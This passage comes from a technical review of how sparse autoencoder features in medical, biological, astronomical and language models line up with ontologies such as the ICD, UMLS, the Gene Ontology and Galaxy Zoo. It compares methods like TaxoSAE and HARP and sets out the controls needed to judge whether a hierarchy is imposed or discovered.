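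Feature selection also influenced the map, which contains only features that predict later diagnoses recorded as ICD codes. The groups are therefore weak evidence of how the full set of features is organised. The links between individual features and later diagnoses are more reliable. Of 4,463 links found at the first site, 69.3% held in another group of patients there and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the links from scans and reports held. One report feature for cirrhosis predicted 39 of the 141 outcomes, including liver cancer and high pressure in the portal vein. Cirrhosis can lead to both, so these are conceptual relations.

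The researchers repeated the analysis with diagnosis groups derived from ICD codes in place of SAE features. Fewer of those links held up, 49.1% in the first test and 63.9% at the second site. The features may have done better because they describe disease better than the codes do, or only because a feature's activation can vary continuously with the severity of a finding on a scan, while a code is either present or absent and may be missing because nobody entered it. The result supports using SAE features to find risk markers more than it supports any claim about the features' hierarchy.

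### Genes that are active together

Biology has similar ontologies. Single-cell models, which learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells, are a useful contrast because researchers can test some relations by experiment. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* trained an SAE on one such model, AIDO.Cell, and compared its features with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of gene functions. About 64% of the SAE features had a significant match, versus about 34% for the raw dense activations.

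*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two larger sets of features, 82,525 from all layers of the model Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that most activated each feature overlapped with a known gene group more than chance would predict. On average, 52% of the Geneformer features and 31% of the scGPT features had a match in at least one of five databases. Features that were often active together formed groups with clear themes, such as cell division or metabolism.

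Kendiukhov also reports that 99.8% of the Geneformer features matched none of the axes found by singular value decomposition, a standard method closely related to principal component analysis. But he compared several thousand features per layer with only 50 axes and counted a match only when the cosine was above 0.7, so most features could not have matched. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that SAEs are needed to find the biology.

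The test of causal relations is more informative. Kendiukhov used experiments that had suppressed individual transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, and checked whether features for each factor's known target genes responded specifically. They did for only 3 of 48 factors. Retraining the SAEs on cells from several tissues raised this to 5 of 48. The models had learned which genes tend to be active together, but little about which genes control others. An SAE trained on patient records could likewise link a drug to a disease without representing that the drug treats it.

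### Galaxies and the limits of existing categories

Astronomers classify galaxies by shape with a decision tree of questions from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers label images. Wu and Walmsley (2025), in *Re-envisioning Euclid Galaxy Morphology*, compared these labels with SAE features and with principal components, the directions along which the dense embeddings vary most. They used images from the Euclid space telescope and two models. Zoobot had learned from the volunteers' labels, while the other model had learned without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. For each component or feature, the researchers found its strongest correlation with any label, then averaged over the top 5 or top 64:

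| Method | Zoobot, top 5 | Zoobot, top 64 | Model without labels, top 5 | Model without labels, top 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| SAE features | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

In Zoobot, the first few principal components mostly matched existing categories, and did so more closely than the most active SAE features. This is unsurprising because Zoobot had learned to predict those categories, and the broadest distinctions should account for the most variation. Nava and Wyart's theory of word vectors predicts the same for the broad branches of a taxonomy. Later components matched the categories poorly, but many SAE features still matched them well.

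Other SAE features captured things that the decision tree leaves out, such as dust lanes in disc galaxies seen from the side, or elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. SAEs can thus recover a human classification and also go beyond it. A feature that correlates weakly with the classification may still be meaningful, but it isn't necessarily a discovery. In the model without labels, most of the strongest matches were with image faults, such as saturated stars, and some features remained hard to interpret.

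Medical features that don't fit the ICD need the same caution, because they could represent either a syndrome that the ICD splits up or the way one hospital records its patients. *Glyph*'s tests at several hospitals help distinguish these possibilities, because a quirk of one hospital's records is unlikely to predict disease at another.

### The missing comparison with medical ontologies

None of these medical studies correlates both a language model's sparse codes for medical terms and its dense activations with distances in SNOMED CT or the ICD. Vaidyanathan and colleagues come closest, using expert ICD labels, eleven models and dense baselines. But their 17 chapters are all on the same level of the ICD, so any two are the same distance apart. A model could separate the chapters perfectly without representing any finer hierarchy.

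Vaidyanathan and colleagues' notes also have more specific diagnosis codes, which could supply the missing levels. One could average the sparse codes of all notes on each specific diagnosis, such as bacterial pneumonia, and run RSA on these averages and the matching dense averages. The diagnosis labels would be a problem, because hospitals sometimes copy them from earlier visits or add them for billing. This is partly why the researchers used only the chapter of each note's main code.

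Testing disease names alone would avoid the errors in hospital coding but might miss many relevant features. In the Qwen models, fewer than three of the ten best features for a chapter were active on a diagnosis given alone. A convincing test would therefore need both names and notes, with the sparse and dense vectors taken from the same tokens.

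## Autoencoders trained to follow a given ontology

Researchers can build an ontology into an SAE's training loss instead of checking the SAE against the ontology after training. Such an SAE can be useful for interpreting or editing a model. But its agreement with the ontology comes partly from the loss, so that agreement is weaker evidence of how the model itself organises concepts.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did this without a hierarchy. They first trained an ordinary SAE on GPT-2 activations, then continued training with labels that tied each of 6 or 20 relations, such as "birth city", to its own reserved feature, called a slot. At least 10,000 other features remained free to represent everything else. In the simpler of two tasks, replacing one active slot with another changed the model's answer as intended 94.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that the match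 between slots and concepts comes from the supervised training and need not reflect the model's own organisation.

### From cow to mammal to vertebrate

*TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds is-a links between the slots. H-SAE and Matryoshka SAEs also have general and specific levels, but in TaxoSAE a given taxonomy specifies in advance which concepts belong at each level. One of its two taxonomies has 18 animals, grouped into six classes (mammal, bird, amphibian, fish, insect and mollusc) and two top-level groups (vertebrate and invertebrate).

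TaxoSAE has one SAE for each level. For the question "How many years does a cow typically live?", the animal-level SAE reads the model's dense vector at the last token, $h^{(0)}$. It has 18 slots for the animals, 20 for the properties that a question can ask about, such as lifespan, and 10,000 free features. The class-level SAE then reads the animal-level SAE's reconstruction, and the top-level SAE reads the class-level one's. At level $k$,

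$$z^{(k)} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(k)} h^{(k-1)} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(k)}, \qquad h^{(k)} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(k)} z^{(k)} + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(k)}$$

Guo and colleagues labelled each training question with the animal and the property it asks about, but not with the animal's class or top-level group. A softmax turns the activations of the 18 animal slots into probabilities that add up to 1. For a question about a cow, the loss is $-\ln p(\text{cow})$, which is small when the cow slot is much more active than the other animal slots.

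To set the class-level target, the method adds up these probabilities within each class of the taxonomy and picks the class with the highest total. Suppose that, early in training, the probabilities are 0.35 for eagle, 0.30 for cow, 0.20 for antelope and 0.10 for bat, with 0.05 spread over the rest. The three mammals add up to 0.60, so "mammal" becomes the target, even though eagle has the highest single probability. If the class-level SAE gives mammal a probability of 0.7, its loss is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$, and training reduces this by making the mammal slot more active relative to the other classes. Questions about cows, antelopes and bats therefore all train the mammal slot. The same addition one level up makes "vertebrate" the next target.

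Other loss terms train the property slots on their own labels, encourage accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and keep the slots from duplicating information. They also train a small network to answer the question from the slots alone.

This design gives every concept at most one parent, and its softmax makes the concepts at each level compete, so it would need changes for SNOMED CT. For example, bacterial pneumonia could not fully activate the slots for both pneumonia and bacterial infection if they were at the same level. A separate yes-or-no loss for each slot would avoid this competition.

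### What the slots can read and change

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small separately on each taxonomy until it answered every training question correctly. The training questions for the animals included 1,126 about the taxonomy itself, such as "Is a cow a mammal?" The other taxonomy covers facts about 20 invented people. Its 18 relations, such as "birth city" and "employer", are grouped into six broader ones, such as "place of birth", and those into three top-level ones, such as "life places". The researchers made up the two upper levels.

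The main baselines were stacks of ordinary SAEs, in which the researchers used labels to pick the best single feature for each concept. A hybrid baseline combined TaxoSAE's lowest level with ordinary SAEs above it. The table gives percentages, with the best baseline in brackets.

| Test | Biographies | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Middle level, from questions about specific concepts | 100.0 (82.1) | 86.9 (53.1) |
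| Top level, from questions about middle-level concepts | 92.0 (60.7) | 86.6 (64.7) |
| Top level, from questions about top-level concepts | 87.8 (69.2) | 50.6 (45.4) |
| Swapping specific concepts | 84.7 (81.8) | 43.6 (40.5) |
| Swapping middle-level concepts | 41.8 (16.3) | 27.6 (25.5) |
| Middle level, for unseen concepts | 91.4 (75.9) | 63.9 (26.0) |

The largest gain in readout is 31.3 points on questions about middle- and top-level concepts, which the SAEs were not trained on. The largest gains are 25.5 points for swapping and 37.9 points for placing unseen concepts, and the three gains do not all come from the same taxonomy. For the animals, the gain in swapping classes was only 2.1 points, less than the standard deviation between training runs (2.4). TaxoSAE usually activated the correct vertebrate or invertebrate slot for questions about cows or mammals, but it was at chance on questions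 about vertebrates or invertebrates themselves.

The results also depend on the layer. Guo and colleagues chose layer 9 for the animal experiment using only tests on specific concepts. At layer 10, swapping classes succeeded 54.5% of the time, about twice as often as at layer 9. When they repeated the biography experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B, TaxoSAE again beat the baselines, but swapping middle-level concepts succeeded only 13.7% of the time.

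To swap two concepts, the researchers set the original concept's slot to zero, activate the other concept's slot, and feed the decoded vector back into GPT-2. If they replace cow with eagle in "What covers a cow's body?", the right answer becomes "feathers". A swap between classes succeeds only if GPT-2's most likely answers include every answer that applies to the new class but not the old one. Because the score depends on GPT-2's own output, it is better evidence of an effect on the model than Diera and Scherp's probe margins.

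Suppressing individual slots in TaxoSAE reduced accuracy on questions about the suppressed concept to 0–2% and left accuracy on other questions at 91–100%. With the ordinary SAEs, suppressing a class feature reduced accuracy on other animal questions to 43%. TaxoSAE therefore provides selective control, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 normally identifies a cow as a mammal before answering a question about cows.

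### The same labels in a flat autoencoder

Guo and colleagues tested whether the stack was necessary by training a single flat SAE in the style of AlignSAE. It had slots for all 27 biographical concepts and was given labels for all three levels.

The flat SAE identified the concepts about as well as TaxoSAE did. Both scored 100% on questions about specific relations, and on questions about the middle level the flat SAE scored 69.3% and TaxoSAE 69.8%. But swapping specific relations succeeded 5.5% of the time in the flat SAE and 84.7% in TaxoSAE. Supervision was therefore enough to identify the concepts, but TaxoSAE's stack made editing specific relations much more reliable.

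Swapping one concept for another is easier in TaxoSAE because of how its slots divide the information. In the flat SAE, a question about someone's birth city activates the slots for "birth city", "place of birth" and "life places". Swapping "birth city" for "employer" leaves the other two active, so the decoded vector mixes "employer" with "place of birth". TaxoSAE's lowest level has no slot for "place of birth", so the "birth city" slot probably carries that information too. This resembles absorption, but here it helps with the edit, and the general concept still has its own slot at the next level.

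The comparison is somewhat unfair to the flat SAE, because the researchers edited only the slot at one level. Changing all three slots together would be a better test. The researchers also tested whether the upper slots changed to match the edit, and TaxoSAE scored 100% and the flat SAE 0%. The flat SAE could not have passed, because nothing recalculates its upper slots.

Another ablation removed the taxonomic loss from TaxoSAE, and both readout and swapping collapsed. This is weak evidence about the value of the hierarchy, because the same loss also ties the specific concepts to their slots. Without that loss, TaxoSAE could not read out even the 18 specific relations.

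### Counting the features that share a concept

*Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* (ICML 2026) describes HARP, a method that uses a medical ontology to address fragmentation. This is the problem that a sparse dictionary can split one finding on a chest X-ray across many features, which makes it hard for a clinician to check what the model relied on.

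The paper's measure, the Concept Fragmentation Score (CFS), is the "effective number of sparse features used by each supported clinical concept". An effective number counts strong features more than weak ones. Guo and colleagues calculate the equivalent measure for TaxoSAE as

$$N(u) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \rho_{u,j} \ln \rho_{u,j}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{u,j}$ is feature $j$'s share of the total average activation on inputs with concept $u$. The following invented examples use this formula for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs:

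| Shares of activation | Effective number of features |
|---|---|
| One feature with everything | 1 |
| Four features with 25% each | 4 |
| One feature with 70%, three with 10% each | 2.6 |
| One feature with 50%, fifty with 1% each | 14.1 |

In the last example, one feature clearly dominates, but the many weak ones still raise the score to 14.1. A concept can therefore have a single good feature despite a high score. A low score doesn't guarantee such a feature either. If a single feature for "abnormal X-ray" responded to every finding, each finding would get a perfect score of 1, but the code would not distinguish pleural effusion from a broken rib. Feature hedging in a small dictionary could have a similar effect.

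Fragmentation scores therefore need to be read alongside tests of whether the features distinguish concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes two such tests. The first adds features one at a time until the F-score for their match with a labelled attribute stops improving. The second checks whether the matched features respond correctly to pairs of images that differ only in that attribute.

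### Aligning chest X-rays with UMLS

HARP takes UMLS concepts from the radiology report for each X-ray study and trains the sparse code of the images to align with them. It makes the comparison in a Poincaré ball, a curved space that suits trees. The distance between two points inside the ball is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert u\rVert^2)(1-\lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

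The same gap represents a greater distance near the edge. Moving outwards by 0.1 from the centre covers a distance of 0.20, but moving from 0.85 to 0.95 covers 1.15. The edge therefore has room for many specific concepts that are far from one another but all fairly close to a general concept nearer the centre. *HCOE* (2026), which learns such vectors for clinical codes, shows this pattern for endocrine diseases, with broad categories near the centre and detailed ICD codes near the edge.

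On held-out X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, HARP reduced the CFS from 76.9 to 22.3 (lower is better) without harming reconstruction. The baseline also used an ontology, but applied it to each feature separately and in ordinary Euclidean space.

HARP differs from the baseline in its geometry and in applying the loss to the whole study instead of single features. The paper also tested a variant that used the Poincaré ball but still treated each feature separately. This variant collapsed and had a worse CFS, so curved space alone does not produce the improvement. Testing a study-level loss in Euclidean space would show whether curved space is needed.

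One plausible reason for the failure is that a report describes the whole study without specifying which feature should represent each finding, so a study-level loss doesn't constrain how the SAE divides the findings among its features. But this loss may also introduce conceptual relations. Reports often mention fluid in the lungs together with an enlarged heart, so a code trained to match whole reports could link the two even if they are far apart in the hierarchy.

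The dictionary trained on MIMIC-CXR also reduced the CFS on three other X-ray collections (CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14 and OpenI) without retraining. Linear probes improved on NIH and OpenI and performed about the same on CheXpert. These results make it unlikely that HARP reduced fragmentation simply by merging different findings into one feature. They also show that the benefit is not limited to one hospital's images, but not how HARP would handle findings missing from its training reports.

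### Imposed and discovered structure

A taxonomy is discovered if it appears in an SAE whose training never used it, and imposed if the loss rewards the SAE for following it. An intermediate case is a taxonomy that labels can help to extract, because the dense vectors contain the necessary information even though an ordinary SAE would not arrange its features that way. TaxoSAE and HARP show that a hierarchy can be extracted or imposed, but not that an ordinary SAE had already learned one.

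*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) gives the clearest case of imposed structure. Its method arranges concept embeddings in a hierarchy and requires the sparse code to follow it. This is meant to prevent explanations that contradict the hierarchy, which can occur even when the predicted class is right. Because the method enforces this consistency, the consistency isn't evidence that the image model uses the same hierarchy, and a mistake in the supplied hierarchy could produce a consistent but wrong explanation.

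TaxoSAE's readout scores are also less informative than they look, because all its encoders and decoders are linear. Combining the equations for the animal and class levels gives

$$z^{(2)} = W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(2)} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(1)} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(1)}\, h^{(0)} + \text{constant}$$

so the mammal slot's activation is just a weighted sum of the original dense activations. A linear probe on these activations could compute exactly the same scores. Guo and colleagues did not train one, although the flat SAE's similar readout suggests that it would do about as well.

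A dense supervised probe would be useful for HARP too, because the image model itself may represent some findings poorly. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) adjusts for this by normalising its concept scores according to how linearly accessible each class is in the original model.

Training on a shuffled ontology would test whether the true hierarchy matters. Guo and colleagues could have put cow, frog and octopus in one invented class and grouped the other animals just as arbitrarily. With 768 dimensions and only 18 animals, a linear map can probably assign the animals to almost any six groups, so TaxoSAE might recover the invented classes nearly as well as the real ones. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found a similar problem in dense vectors, where categories of random objects produced much the same geometry as real categories.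 For HARP, one could keep the concepts in each report but shuffle their places in the UMLS hierarchy. If the CFS still fell to about 22, the improvement would be due to the reports rather than the hierarchy.

Guo and colleagues report no results for a shuffled taxonomy, but their test on unseen animals is harder to pass with an arbitrary taxonomy. They asked about 24 animals that had no slots, four from each class. TaxoSAE chose the right class for 63.9% of the questions, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It was right at least 99% of the time for 12 of the animals, but often wrong for others, including sparrow, goldfish and ant.

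This is the best evidence in the study that the dense vectors contain a taxonomy beyond the trained examples. But every unseen animal had relatives among the trained ones. A question about pigs usually activated the slot for cow, so the mammal slot could activate correctly because pigs resemble cows, without representing what all mammals share. When the slot activated at the animal level was for an animal from the wrong class, the class level was right only 31.1% of the time, which is still better than guessing. The test of unseen biographical relations has a further weakness, because some relation names hint at the category they belong to, as "birth hospital" does for "place of birth".

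Holding out a whole branch would be a stricter test. For example, one could remove every fish from TaxoSAE's training, then check whether questions about salmon and tuna activate the vertebrate slot. Sakata and colleagues ran this kind of test on dense activations. For a medical SAE, one could leave out all lung infections and check whether pneumonia still activates the slot for infectious disease. Guo and colleagues held out only individual concepts. HARP's abstract reports tests on new datasets but not on new branches, and it doesn't mention a shuffled ontology or a dense probe.

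These controls are particularly important for medical image models, whose own representations may not follow the ontology well. *Measuring and Aligning Abstraction in Vision-Language Models with Medical Taxonomies* (2026) tested several models that classify chest X-rays. The models did well on standard measures but still made errors across distant branches of a medical taxonomy. Fine-tuning with the taxonomy reduced the most severe errors. If a sparse code for such a model follows the ontology well, much of that order could therefore have come from the training labels.

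An SAE trained with an ontology can still help to evaluate an ordinary one. If researchers train both on the same dense vectors, the supervised SAE indicates how much of the hierarchy a sparse code can express when trained to do so. Running RSA on both, with concepts from branches that neither the labels nor the ontology loss covered, would show how much less of the hierarchy the ordinary SAE captures.
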